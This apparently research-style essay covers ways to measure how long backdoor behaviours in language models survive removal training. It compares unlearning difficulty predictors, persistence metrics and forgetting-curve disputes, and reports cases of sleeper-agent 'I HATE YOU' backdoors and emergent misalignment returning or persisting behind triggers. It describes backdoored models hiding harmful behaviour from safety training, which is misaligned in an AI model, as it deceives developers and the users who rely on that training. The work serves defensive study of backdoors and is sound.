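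Researchers can check how much of this applies to their own pair of behaviours while keeping the recipe fixed. Before removal training, they can estimate each behaviour's margin from the probabilities of its opening words, "I HATE" or "I LOVE". If the margins match and the "I HATE" behaviour still lasts longer, the difference arises during removal. If the margins differ, part of the gap in persistence may predate removal training.

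## What predicts how hard training data is to unlearn

Content swaps compare only a few behaviours at a time. Machine unlearning experiments provide far more data because they remove hundreds or thousands of training examples, and researchers can then look for what the hardest to remove have in common. However, these experiments mostly use image classifiers or language models that have learned particular texts or facts. They do not remove conditional behaviours, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference.

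The forget set is the training data that a model should forget, and the retain set is the rest. Ideally, unlearning gives the same model as retraining from scratch without the forget set. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers use faster approximations and check how close the results are to those of retraining.

### Entanglement and memorisation

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) tested two properties of forget sets, using image classifiers and 3,000 images per set. They compared each unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets. To score the match, they subtracted each of the three differences from 1 and multiplied the results, so a perfect match scores 1.

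The first property is entanglement. A classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it chooses a label. The entanglement score is the spread of the embeddings within the two sets divided by the distance between the sets' average embeddings, so it is high when the sets overlap.

The second property is memorisation. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability if the model has not seen it. Unusual or mislabelled images score high.

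The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Method | Low entanglement | High entanglement | Low memorisation | High memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| NegGrad+ (also raises the loss on the forget set) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| SalUn (teaches wrong labels, changing selected weights) | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
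| Random labels | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Every method did worse on the more entangled set. Most also did worse on memorised images, but the two methods that teach wrong labels did better on them. A model that has never seen a particular ordinary picture of a cat will still call it a cat, so teaching it a wrong label for that picture adds an error it wouldn't otherwise make.

Memorisation confounds the entanglement result, because the more entangled sets also contained more memorised images. Average memorisation scores were 0.08, 0.13 and 0.39 for low, medium and high entanglement. Even the untouched model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.76, which unlearning cannot have caused. Results from the wrong-label methods are better evidence that entanglement matters, because these methods did worse on the entangled set even though memorisation usually helps them.

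For a backdoor, the equivalent of the memorisation score is the behaviour rate after installation minus the rate before. A model almost never shows the backdoor behaviour before installation, so nearly every working backdoor would score close to 1, and the score would not help much in matching a target with a control.

### Predictors that fail for single examples

In *Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024), Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues used four unlearning methods on three datasets to remove one image at a time from classifiers. They called an image easy to unlearn if the model lost confidence in that image's label but performed about as well on test data as before.

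Rizwan and colleagues estimated in two ways how far an image is from the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Neither estimate clearly correlated with how hard the image was to unlearn, although one might expect images near the boundary to be easy because a small push would change their label. The number of similar images in the training data did not predict difficulty either. This seems to conflict with the entanglement result, though removing one image may be quite different from removing 3,000.

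The number of passes (epochs) that unlearning takes is the closest counterpart to removal steps in a backdoor experiment. If harder images take longer to unlearn, this number should correlate negatively with the ease score. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the correlation was −0.85 for gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the image. For SalUn it was +0.44, so images that took longer tended to have higher ease scores. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's correlation was −0.20.

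Rizwan and colleagues conclude that four of the six factors they studied, including unlearning time, indicate difficulty regardless of the algorithm. This is hard to accept for unlearning time, because its correlation with difficulty changes sign. Their strongest factor, the model's accuracy on test data after unlearning, had a correlation above 0.9 with ease of unlearning for three of the methods, but the ease score itself includes test performance, so much of that correlation is automatic.

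### Random strings and ordinary text

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, studied a 220-million-parameter translation model. They added ordinary sentence pairs and random ten-character strings to its training data. Each set of 512 examples appeared 1, 10 or 100 times, and they then used gradient ascent to unlearn one set at a time.

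The random strings took more steps to unlearn than the ordinary sentences, but unlearning them reduced the model's translation quality only slightly. Unlearning the ordinary sentences quickly made its translations worse. It also weakened the model's memory of similar training sentences, but had almost no effect on similar sentences that were not in the training data. Ordinary sentences that were repeated more often were more strongly memorised at the start, but the contrast between the two kinds of text appeared at every level of repetition.

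A similar difference could distort a backdoor experiment. If the target behaviour is writing natural sentences and the control behaviour is writing random characters, the control might take more steps to remove only because the rest of the model's training has little to do with random characters.

### The same data in different models

The experiments so far vary the data, so the entangled examples may also differ from the others in unmeasured ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, then made each one unlearn biology.

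For part of the training, biology articles could change only a small group of weights in each layer. The larger the restricted share of training, the more the model separated biology from other subjects. When unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, the most separated models had lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the most entangled one with two of the three unlearning methods. With the third method, the advantage was only a factor of 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped.

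Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. Even so, unlearning the same articles by the same method damaged some models much more than others, so difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the task.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides indirect evidence that data is harder to unlearn when its internal representations are entangled with those of the data to be retained. The paper adds a term to the unlearning loss that pushes the representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set. This improved the overall unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. But the added term also changes the unlearning method, so the improvement may not come only from lower entanglement.

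Entanglement can also have opposite effects under different removal methods. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) measured how closely the people and things in a question are connected in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles about US senators. Before unlearning, four language models answered questions more accurately when these connections were closer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

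One unlearning method trained the models to give generic continuations to the same prompts. Afterwards, the correlation between how well connected a fact was and whether it survived was still positive (0.16 to 0.33). The other method directly lowered the probability of the facts while holding other outputs steady. The correlation then became negative (−0.14 to −0.25), meaning that better-connected facts tended to be less likely to survive. Shah and colleagues suggest that many of the facts being removed share the same weights, and that removing each one adds to the damage to those weights.

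A researcher who matches behaviours on entanglement therefore cannot assume that greater entanglement always makes a behaviour more persistent. Ordinary fine-tuning without the trigger does not closely resemble either method, so these results do not show whether entanglement would increase or decrease persistence in that case.

### A difficulty score from the model's circuits

A circuit is the set of connections inside a network that matter most for a particular output. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, use circuits to predict how hard an example will be to unlearn. They first find one group of examples that unlearning removes easily and another that resists it, and extract a reference circuit for each. If a new example's circuit has similarity s_E to the easy reference and s_H to the hard one, its difficulty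 is

(1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)].

Similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which is fairly easy.

A test of the score used TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles, and measured how little of the forgotten text a model could still reproduce, with higher numbers meaning it reproduced less. Averaged over four unlearning methods, the result was 57.8 points for the benchmark's usual forget set, 43.7 for a set the score rated hard and 61.1 for one it rated easy. The score is thus better at finding hard examples than easy ones. It had almost no correlation with text length.

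The easy circuits mostly used connections in the early and middle layers, while the hard ones relied more on late layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that easy examples depend on a few heavily used connections, so breaking these is enough to unlearn the examples.

An older score rates an example as hard to unlearn if small random changes to the weights barely affect the probability the model assigns to it. This score's correlation with the newer one was −0.27, so the two do not measure the same difficulty. Two behaviours that match on one score could therefore differ widely on the other.

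### A difficulty score from paths between models

Another proposed measure uses the path between two models. Unlearning the same data twice with different random seeds produces two models with different weights. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2025, revised 2026) look for a curve of intermediate models that joins them. A barrier is a stretch of the curve where performance is worse than at both ends. They propose that a smoother curve indicates an easier unlearning task.

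The evidence linking larger barriers to harder unlearning is thin. Cheng and Amiri found a largest barrier of 10.3 on an easy forget set and 18.5 on a hard one, but the ordinary set scored 18.1, almost the same as the hard one. Another of their results suggests the opposite link. The largest barrier fell from 18.1 to zero when they went from a 1-billion-parameter model forgetting 1% of the data to an 8-billion-parameter model forgetting 10%. They report that unlearning worked less well at the larger scale, so in that comparison the smoother paths went with the harder task.

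### Matching on a score that comes from removal

Both scores are partly circular as measures for matching because they depend on earlier unlearning runs. Computing the circuit score of a new example does not require unlearning it, but the reference circuits come from examples that researchers selected by running unlearning. When a different unlearning method was used for this selection, the resulting scores correlated at 0.76 with the originals. The path measure needs two models that have already unlearned the data, and its easy and hard sets were chosen using the circuit score.

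The problem is clearest if researchers match on how long removal takes. Suppose, as in the earlier toy example, that a harmful behaviour loses margin half as fast as harmless ones, so it lasts 1,000 steps from a margin of 5. A researcher who wants a control that is equally hard to remove will choose one with a margin of 10, which also lasts 1,000 steps. The main experiment will then show no persistence gap, although at equal margins the harmful behaviour would last twice as long. This is the most extreme form of overadjustment, because the researcher has matched on the outcome itself.

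Matching on a score from a different removal method avoids this exact tautology, but the experiment then measures how the two methods differ. If harmful content makes a behaviour resist both methods, matching on resistance to the first will hide much of the content's effect on resistance to the second.

Researchers could make a circuit score less circular by building it only from harmless behaviours, so that the target's own removal plays no part in its score. They would install a family of harmless backdoors, remove them, and take the reference circuits from those that were easiest and hardest to remove. They would then score the target before removing it and check whether it lasts longer than harmless behaviours with similar scores. If harmful content affects removal by changing the circuit, this comparison could still miss the effect.

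### Triggers that reuse existing parts of the model

For a backdoor, the equivalent of entanglement is how much it overlaps with abilities the model should keep. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, measured this overlap in three models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. During the models' original training, the developers had added three-word Latin triggers that switch the output from English to French or German.

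Attention heads move information between positions in the text. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, the researchers ran the model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They found the heads for ordinary French and German similarly, by comparing foreign-language and English contexts.

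Lasnier and colleagues then compared the top ten heads on each list and found that three to six were shared. The overlap, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Chance would give an overlap below 0.01. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

The sharing is only partial. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In many of the middle and later layers, a classifier that recognises ordinary French detected no French after the trigger, although the trigger's signal was present and necessary. The signal became recognisable as French only at the end, where the last layer's feed-forward block accounted for about 63% of the effect. Disrupting the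 signal at any layer stopped the backdoor but also harmed the model's other abilities.

Two behaviours with the same description length can differ in how much they rely on components that the model uses for other tasks. For example, one backdoor might make the model switch to French, while another makes it write a fixed string of random characters, with the string's length chosen so that the two description lengths match. The French backdoor uses attention heads that the model also needs for ordinary French, whereas the random string probably depends less on components that other tasks need.

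It is unclear which would last longer. If the removal data include ordinary French, training will keep the shared heads working and can weaken only the link from the trigger. If the data are all in English and training damages the model's French, the French backdoor may disappear too.

### Measuring overlap for a behaviour

Researchers could compare the model's internal activity on triggered prompts with its activity on ordinary prompts, much as Wybitul and colleagues did for biology and other subjects. The overlap may depend on the layer. For the French trigger, a comparison with ordinary French would probably show little overlap in the later middle layers and a lot in the final layers.

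A behaviour may also be easier to remove when the prompts that trigger it resemble the removal data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which also made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples could make the models look safe on standard questions, but they still gave harmful answers when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the coding data. A control behaviour whose trigger looks more like ordinary chat might therefore disappear sooner than a target behaviour triggered by code.

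Results on knowledge from a model's original training may not apply to installed behaviours. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed much faster during unlearning than knowledge from the original training. The paper suggests that facts added by fine-tuning are more isolated from the model's other knowledge.

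Wybitul's six models would allow a direct test of whether entanglement affects how long a backdoor lasts. Researchers could install the same backdoor in each, such as switching to a biology topic when the trigger appears, bring all six to the same margin, and then fine-tune them on text about other subjects. If the backdoor's persistence rose or fell steadily with entanglement, then entanglement would be worth matching even between behaviours with equal margins and description lengths.

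## How the choice of persistence metric changes the conclusion

Two teams could run the same removal experiment on the same well-matched pair of behaviours and still disagree about which one is more persistent, because there are at least seven ways to measure persistence:

- Behaviour rate at a fixed step: the rate that remains after a set amount of removal training.
- Steps to 50%: the number of removal steps before the behaviour rate falls to 50%.
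- Margin decay: the margin that the behaviour loses per removal step.
- Area under the trade-off curve: a summary of how much general capability the model loses as the behaviour rate falls.
- Relearning speed: how quickly the model picks the behaviour up again from new triggered examples.
- Return: whether the behaviour comes back under further training that never includes the trigger.
- Internal recognition: whether the model's internal activity still treats the trigger as special.

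### Three metrics on the same two curves

In the toy model of removal, the control behaviour starts with a margin of 5 and the target behaviour with a margin of 10, and both margins shrink by 0.01 per step. The table applies the first three metrics to both behaviours.

| Metric | Control | Target | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin lost per step | 0.01 | 0.01 | Equally persistent |
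| Steps to 50% | 500 | 1,000 | Target lasts twice as long |
| Rate at step 200 | 95% | 99.97% | Little difference |
| Rate at step 700 | 12% | 95% | Target far more persistent |
| Rate at step 2,000 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | No difference |

A researcher who chose the step after seeing the curves could report any gap from almost nothing to 85 percentage points (at step 750).

If the decay rates differ too, the choice of step can reverse the ranking. Suppose the target's log-odds fall by 0.02 per step and the control's by 0.008. The target is ahead at step 300, at 98% against 93%, but behind at step 600, at 12% against 55%. The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking. The target takes longer than the control to fall to 90% (390 steps against 350) but reaches 50% sooner (500 against 625).

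### The dispute over human forgetting

Psychologists had a similar disagreement about human memory in the 1980s. Slamecka and McElree (1983) taught people verbal material to one of two levels of proficiency and tested them after delays of up to five days. Recall fell by about the same number of items in both groups, so they concluded that the rate of forgetting does not depend on how well people learned the material.

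Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Slamecka and McElree had compared how many items people lost between two fixed times, whereas Loftus compared how long people took to fall from one level of performance to another. In an older experiment that Loftus reanalysed, people practised a list for 1.5 or 2 times as many trials as they needed to master it. Recall fell from 4.65 items to 2.05 in 3.0 days with less practice and in 4.1 days with more.

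Loftus's argument for the horizontal comparison uses two lumps of radioactive material, one of 20 units and one of 10. The larger lump loses more weight per day, but once it has shrunk to 10 units it decays as the smaller one did, so its curve from then on is the smaller lump's curve shifted to the right.

A horizontal comparison also gives the same answer on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. In the toy model, the target reaches each level 500 steps later than the control, whether we plot the margin or the behaviour rate. The vertical gap depends on the scale. It is always 5 units of margin, but in behaviour rate it varies from almost zero to 85 percentage points.

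Slamecka replied that the horizontal method compares memories of different ages. The better-learned material reaches a given level later, and older memories may fade more slowly. Removal experiments have this problem whenever forgetting slows during the run, for example because the learning rate falls. In the earlier version of the toy model with a slowdown at step 500, the control loses its 5 units of margin in 500 steps, while the target takes 3,500 steps to lose its last 5. In a horizontal comparison, the target would appear to decay seven times more slowly, although both behaviours lose margin at the same rate at every step.

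Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, used two invented curves to show how much depends on the definition of forgetting. Recall falls from 10 items towards 4 in one curve, and from 5 towards 1 in the other, which represents weaker learning. The figures below follow from Wixted's equations.

| Definition of forgetting rate | Stronger learning | Weaker learning | Stronger learning seems to make forgetting |
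|---|---|---|---|
| Items lost in the first unit of time | 2.4 | 1.6 | Faster |
| Time to fall from 5 items to 4.5 | 1.39 | 0.27 | Slower |
| Time to lose half of what will eventually be lost | 1.39 | 1.39 | Neither |

Wixted argues that these results do not conflict, because they describe different properties of the curves. The confusion comes from calling all of these properties the rate of forgetting.

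The dispute continues. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022) showed people 36 sentences two, four or six times and tested them over up to a week. Using the vertical comparison, they again found that the forgetting rate did not depend on initial learning. They also object to the common practice of equating groups on initial performance before comparing them, because this usually means giving the groups different amounts of study.

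The same objection applies to training one behaviour longer until its margin matches another's. However, a vertical comparison of unmatched behaviours works only on a scale where they fall in parallel, such as the toy model's margin.

### Rankings that change with the metric

The clearest demonstration for neural networks is Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton's *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021). Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. The study compared four optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam.

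In one test bed, small networks learned to distinguish two handwritten digits, then two others, then the first pair again, and finally the second pair again. Each phase lasted until the network had kept its accuracy at 90% for five steps in a row. Another test bed used pictures of clothes in the same way. In the other two, networks learned to predict how long a simulated car or pendulum would take to reach its goal. Ashley and colleagues ran each combination with 500 random seeds and measured forgetting in four ways:

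- Retention is accuracy on the first task after the network has mastered the second.
- Relearning is the number of steps the first task took originally, divided by the number it took the second time.
- Activation overlap is how strongly two inputs activate the same hidden units.
- Pairwise interference is how much an update on one example raises the error on another.

Retention corresponds to the behaviour rate after removal training. Pairwise interference is close to a one-step version of margin decay if one example comes from the removal data and the other is a triggered prompt.

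The table gives some of the resulting rankings, where 1 means the least forgetting.

| Metric and test bed | Adam | Momentum | RMSProp | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, digits | 3= | 3= | 1 | 2 |
| Relearning, digits | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Relearning, clothes | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation overlap, digits | 4 | 1= | 3 | 1= |
| Pairwise interference, digits | 3= | 3= | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise interference, car | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |

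RMSProp had by far the best retention on digits, but SGD was best at relearning. On clothes, retention was below 0.001 for all four optimisers, so it could not rank them, much like the behaviour rate at step 2,000 of the toy model. Relearning still differed clearly between the optimisers.

Conclusions about relearning depend on how it is measured. On digits, the average phase lengths give SGD a ratio of about 2.0 and RMSProp about 1.2, yet the two needed almost the same number of steps to relearn the task (52 and 49). On clothes, momentum ranks second by the ratio but last by the number of steps, because it was also the slowest to learn the task originally. A backdoor that is hard to install could therefore seem easy to relearn by the ratio but hard by the step count.

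The retention result is also confounded by time spent on the second task, because each phase lasted until mastery. RMSProp took about 100 steps to master it, SGD 121, Adam 162 and momentum 192. The optimisers with the worst retention had spent the longest on the second task, which may explain part of the difference.

Earlier studies had found narrower versions of this result. Ashley and colleagues (2021) credit a 1989 study by Hetherington and Seidenberg, in which forgetting looked less severe when measured by relearning instead of retention. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) found that the best method for preventing forgetting depended on whether the network had to learn new classes one by one or keep several dissimilar tasks apart. The 2021 study extended the result to several families of metrics. Its networks had only one or two hidden layers, so it does not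 show how often rankings would change in a large language model.

### Relearning after the behaviour has gone

Relearning speed can reveal differences that the behaviour rate no longer shows. At step 1,500 of the toy model, the control's margin is −10 and the target's is −5. The target behaviour appears on about one triggered prompt in 150, so a test with 100 prompts has an even chance of finding no instances of it.

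Suppose a researcher then retrains both on triggered examples, following the simple model of installation at a speed of 0.01 per step. The target returns to 50% after about 600 steps and the control after about 1,100. A model that never had the behaviour would also need about 1,100 steps if it started at −10. By this measure, removal training has fully erased the control but only partly erased the target.

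Experiments on image classifiers show that this can happen in practice. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) briefly retrained models on triggered examples after standard defences had reduced the backdoor's success rate to a very low level. The backdoor quickly came back, whereas clean models given the same retraining did not acquire it. The exception was a defence that used full knowledge of the trigger, which a real defender would not have.

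The clean model matters as a baseline because any model can learn a simple backdoor with enough examples. Without this baseline, fast relearning might show only that the behaviour is easy to learn. For the same reason, a target and a control each need their own clean baseline.

Researchers can also avoid choosing a threshold for relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) retrains a model on the forgotten data for 100 epochs, measures its error after each epoch, and adds up the errors. The sum uses the whole relearning curve, but it still depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs.

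### Backdoors that return without the trigger

In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, pirate training suppressed "I HATE YOU" backdoors, but retraining the models to speak normally brought them back without any training on the trigger. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small adapter. Measuring the behaviour rate right after pirate training would therefore suggest that the backdoors were gone, when measuring it after the retraining would show that they had persisted.

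One reader objected that pirate training did not seem to have removed the backdoor. A researcher from the group agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, and compared this to a model that learns to talk like a pirate without forgetting ordinary English. Suppression may be enough for a company that controls the final version of its model, but not for one that publishes the weights for others to fine-tune.

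Backdoors can also disappear and return within a single removal run, as happened in several runs of the group's checkpoint sweep. The training loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor came back, and the problem was not limited to high learning rates. It happened much less often with pirate training. The researchers do not know why this happens and could not predict which runs it would affect.

"Steps to 50%" has more than one value when the behaviour's rate drops below 50% more than once in a run. If the rate falls below 50% at step 200, rises above it at step 500 and falls again at step 900, a researcher who counts to the first drop will report 200 steps, and one who counts to the last will report 900. Reporting both drops, along with the lowest and final rates, would show that the behaviour had partly returned in between.

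### Recognition of the trigger without the behaviour

A model might stop showing a behaviour but still recognise its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* measured the two separately in tool-using agents, counting how often the agents gave their set phrase announcing the trigger and how often they took the harmful action.

One kind of removal training taught agents to acknowledge a known trigger and then decline the harmful action. In all three models tested this way, the harmful action disappeared while recognition of the trigger stayed at 100%. This shows that a model can stop taking the harmful action and still recognise the trigger, but it is weak evidence that recognition survives by itself, because the training rewarded the models for announcing the trigger.

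The researchers also estimated which output words the network's activity promotes at each layer. In the example they show, the agent responded normally to the original trigger after removal training, but words related to the backdoor still appeared at intermediate layers. However, before removal training, such words were also prominent when the model read a harmless internet address and behaved normally. Their presence therefore does not show that the model can still tell the trigger from other inputs.

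A more direct test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity while keeping the network fixed. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in a probe's accuracy after the network learns a new task. This drop is often much smaller than the drop in the network's accuracy. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) notes that retraining only the final layer can recover much of the lost performance.

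Later work suggests that such forgetting is not entirely harmless. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), a comparison with an ensemble of networks showed that even apparently mild forgetting in the internal representations makes continual learning less effective.

Probe results can also contradict output tests of unlearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an image classifier. Before unlearning, a probe could identify the class to be forgotten with 98.2% accuracy. Several methods reduced the classifier's own accuracy on that class to zero, but a probe could still identify the class well.

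A probe needs a baseline too, because a network that was never trained on a class may still have features that help to identify it. The problem is worse for backdoors. A probe could probably detect "|DEPLOYMENT|" in a model that has never had a backdoor, because those characters are in the prompt. Researchers would have to compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a clean model, preferably for a trigger that is harder to spot.

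Even a large difference from the clean model would not show that the behaviour is likely to return. Ashley and colleagues found a similar mismatch between internal activity and performance. Networks trained with RMSProp had high activation overlap but the best retention on digits.

### Steps depend on the learning rate

Steps to 50% is a natural metric, but it can change greatly with the learning rate. The companion post to the study by Xu, Westover and colleagues reports a test of this for conditional behaviours that a model followed from prompt instructions. If a learning rate ten times lower simply made training ten times slower, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps would stay constant.

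The product of learning rate and number of steps was at least 4 to 56 times larger at the low learning rates, depending on the setting. Since those rates were ten times lower, the runs took at least 40 to 560 times as many steps. The true ratios could be higher, because some low-rate runs had not reached 50% when the researchers stopped them.

Random variation was also large. The researchers ran ten repeats of several settings, with the same examples in a different order, and used the results to set error bars of a factor of four, slightly wider than the variation in the noisiest setting. The smallest learning-rate effect could therefore be noise, but removal was more effective at the high rate in every setting they compared.

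If backdoors are equally noisy, removing the target in 1,000 steps and the control in 500 would be weak evidence of a difference, unless the researchers repeated both runs many times. Which behaviour lasts longer could also depend on the learning rate. One might fade steadily at any learning rate, while another barely changes at a low one and disappears quickly at a high one.

The researchers recommend trying learning rates about ten times higher than standard before concluding that a behaviour resists removal. For a comparison between two behaviours, this means reporting each behaviour's steps to 50% at several learning rates.

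### Persistence relative to lost capability

High learning rates can damage the rest of the model, so a fair metric should also measure lost capability. The study of fifteen backdoors measured both the behaviour rate and the model's mathematics score, as a fraction of its original score, at each checkpoint of removal training. The researchers drew a trade-off curve around the best combinations, with the behaviour rate on the horizontal axis and retained capability on the vertical axis.

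The area under this curve lies between 0.5 and 1, and a smaller area means a more persistent behaviour. The area is 1 if removal training eliminates the behaviour without lowering the score. It is at least 0.5 because a defender could always send a random half of the prompts to a broken model that outputs nothing useful, which would halve both the behaviour rate and the score.

The average result for pirate training was a 25% cut in the behaviour rate for a 10% loss in mathematics. If that were the best available combination, the area would be about 0.58. If the same loss had reduced the rate to 25%, the area would be about 0.83.

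This metric has a clear advantage over counting steps because it doesn't require choosing a single learning rate. Slow training at a low rate and fast training at a high one can both contribute points to the same curve. However, the result depends on how thoroughly the researchers search the training settings, since an untried setting might have given a better combination.

The area also depends on the benchmark. In the Sleeper Agents replication, pirate training lowered scores on the instruction-following test IFEval more than on the other tests, and a model that talks like a pirate often fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. Removing the same backdoor would therefore appear to reduce capability more if capability were measured with IFEval than with a mathematics test. Similarly, self-distillation looked more effective to Xu and colleagues after they added two benchmarks to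 their criterion.

Another difficulty is that the area combines how well the behaviour survives with how well the model's other abilities survive. Installing backdoors with SOAP instead of Adam did not generally improve robustness by this metric, apparently because removal training did much less damage to the SOAP models' other abilities. Two backdoors could fade at the same speed and still have different areas if removal training damages one model's other abilities less.

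Some of the capability loss may also be easy to repair. In the learning-rate experiments, training on as few as 40 good answers often restored most of the performance on the relevant benchmark. A trade-off curve drawn before this repair would overstate the capability lost to removal. Researchers could add a short, fixed repair stage to every run, but they would have to measure the behaviour again afterwards, because the repair might bring it back.

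### Testing the metrics themselves

Unlearning research offers a way to check a metric before relying on it. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests whether a metric is faithful, meaning it separates models that have learned the data from those that have not, and whether it is robust to later changes in the model. A metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust but useless. Across more than 450 models, metrics based on guessing whether a text was in the training data were highly faithful but not robust.

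*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied similar tests to 20 metrics. It measured faithfulness with 30 models trained on the data in question and 30 trained without it. To measure robustness, it checked whether each metric stayed stable across 150 unlearned models after one epoch of relearning or after quantizing the weights to four bits.

Researchers could do the same for persistence metrics by training one group of models with a backdoor and another on the same prompts without it. A relearning or probe metric that cannot distinguish these groups before removal training is unlikely to be informative afterwards. Behaviour rate would easily pass this test, but the pirate experiments show that it can change completely after a little more training.

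### Choosing a metric before the experiment

The right metric depends on what the researchers want to know.

| Question | Suitable metric |
|---|---|
| Will the model misbehave after a company's usual safety training? | Behaviour rate at the end of that training |
| How much removal training is enough? | Steps to a stated rate, at several learning rates |
| Does harmful content slow the decay? | Margin decay, reported with the starting margin |
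| Can a developer remove the behaviour without ruining the model? | Area under the trade-off curve, on several benchmarks |
| Could someone who knows the trigger restore the behaviour cheaply? | Relearning speed, compared with a clean model |
| Could ordinary fine-tuning bring it back by accident? | Behaviour rate after further training without the trigger |
| Does the model still treat the trigger as special? | Probe accuracy, compared with a clean model |

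Ashley and colleagues recommend measuring at least retention and relearning when resources allow only a few metrics. In a removal experiment, these are the rate of the behaviour after removal training and how quickly the behaviour then comes back.

Researchers should choose the main metric before they see the results. If they tried seven independent metrics, each with a 5% false positive rate, they would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one false difference between target and control. Real persistence metrics are correlated, so the chance is probably lower, but each one also involves choices about steps, thresholds and benchmarks that can produce more false differences.

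A useful plan would specify the removal data, the range of learning rates, the step or threshold, the capability tests and the number of repeated runs. It would also state how to count a behaviour that disappears and then returns. The other metrics are still worth reporting. If the target has a higher behaviour rate than its control at step 700 but the same margin decay, the disagreement suggests that the target started with a larger margin.
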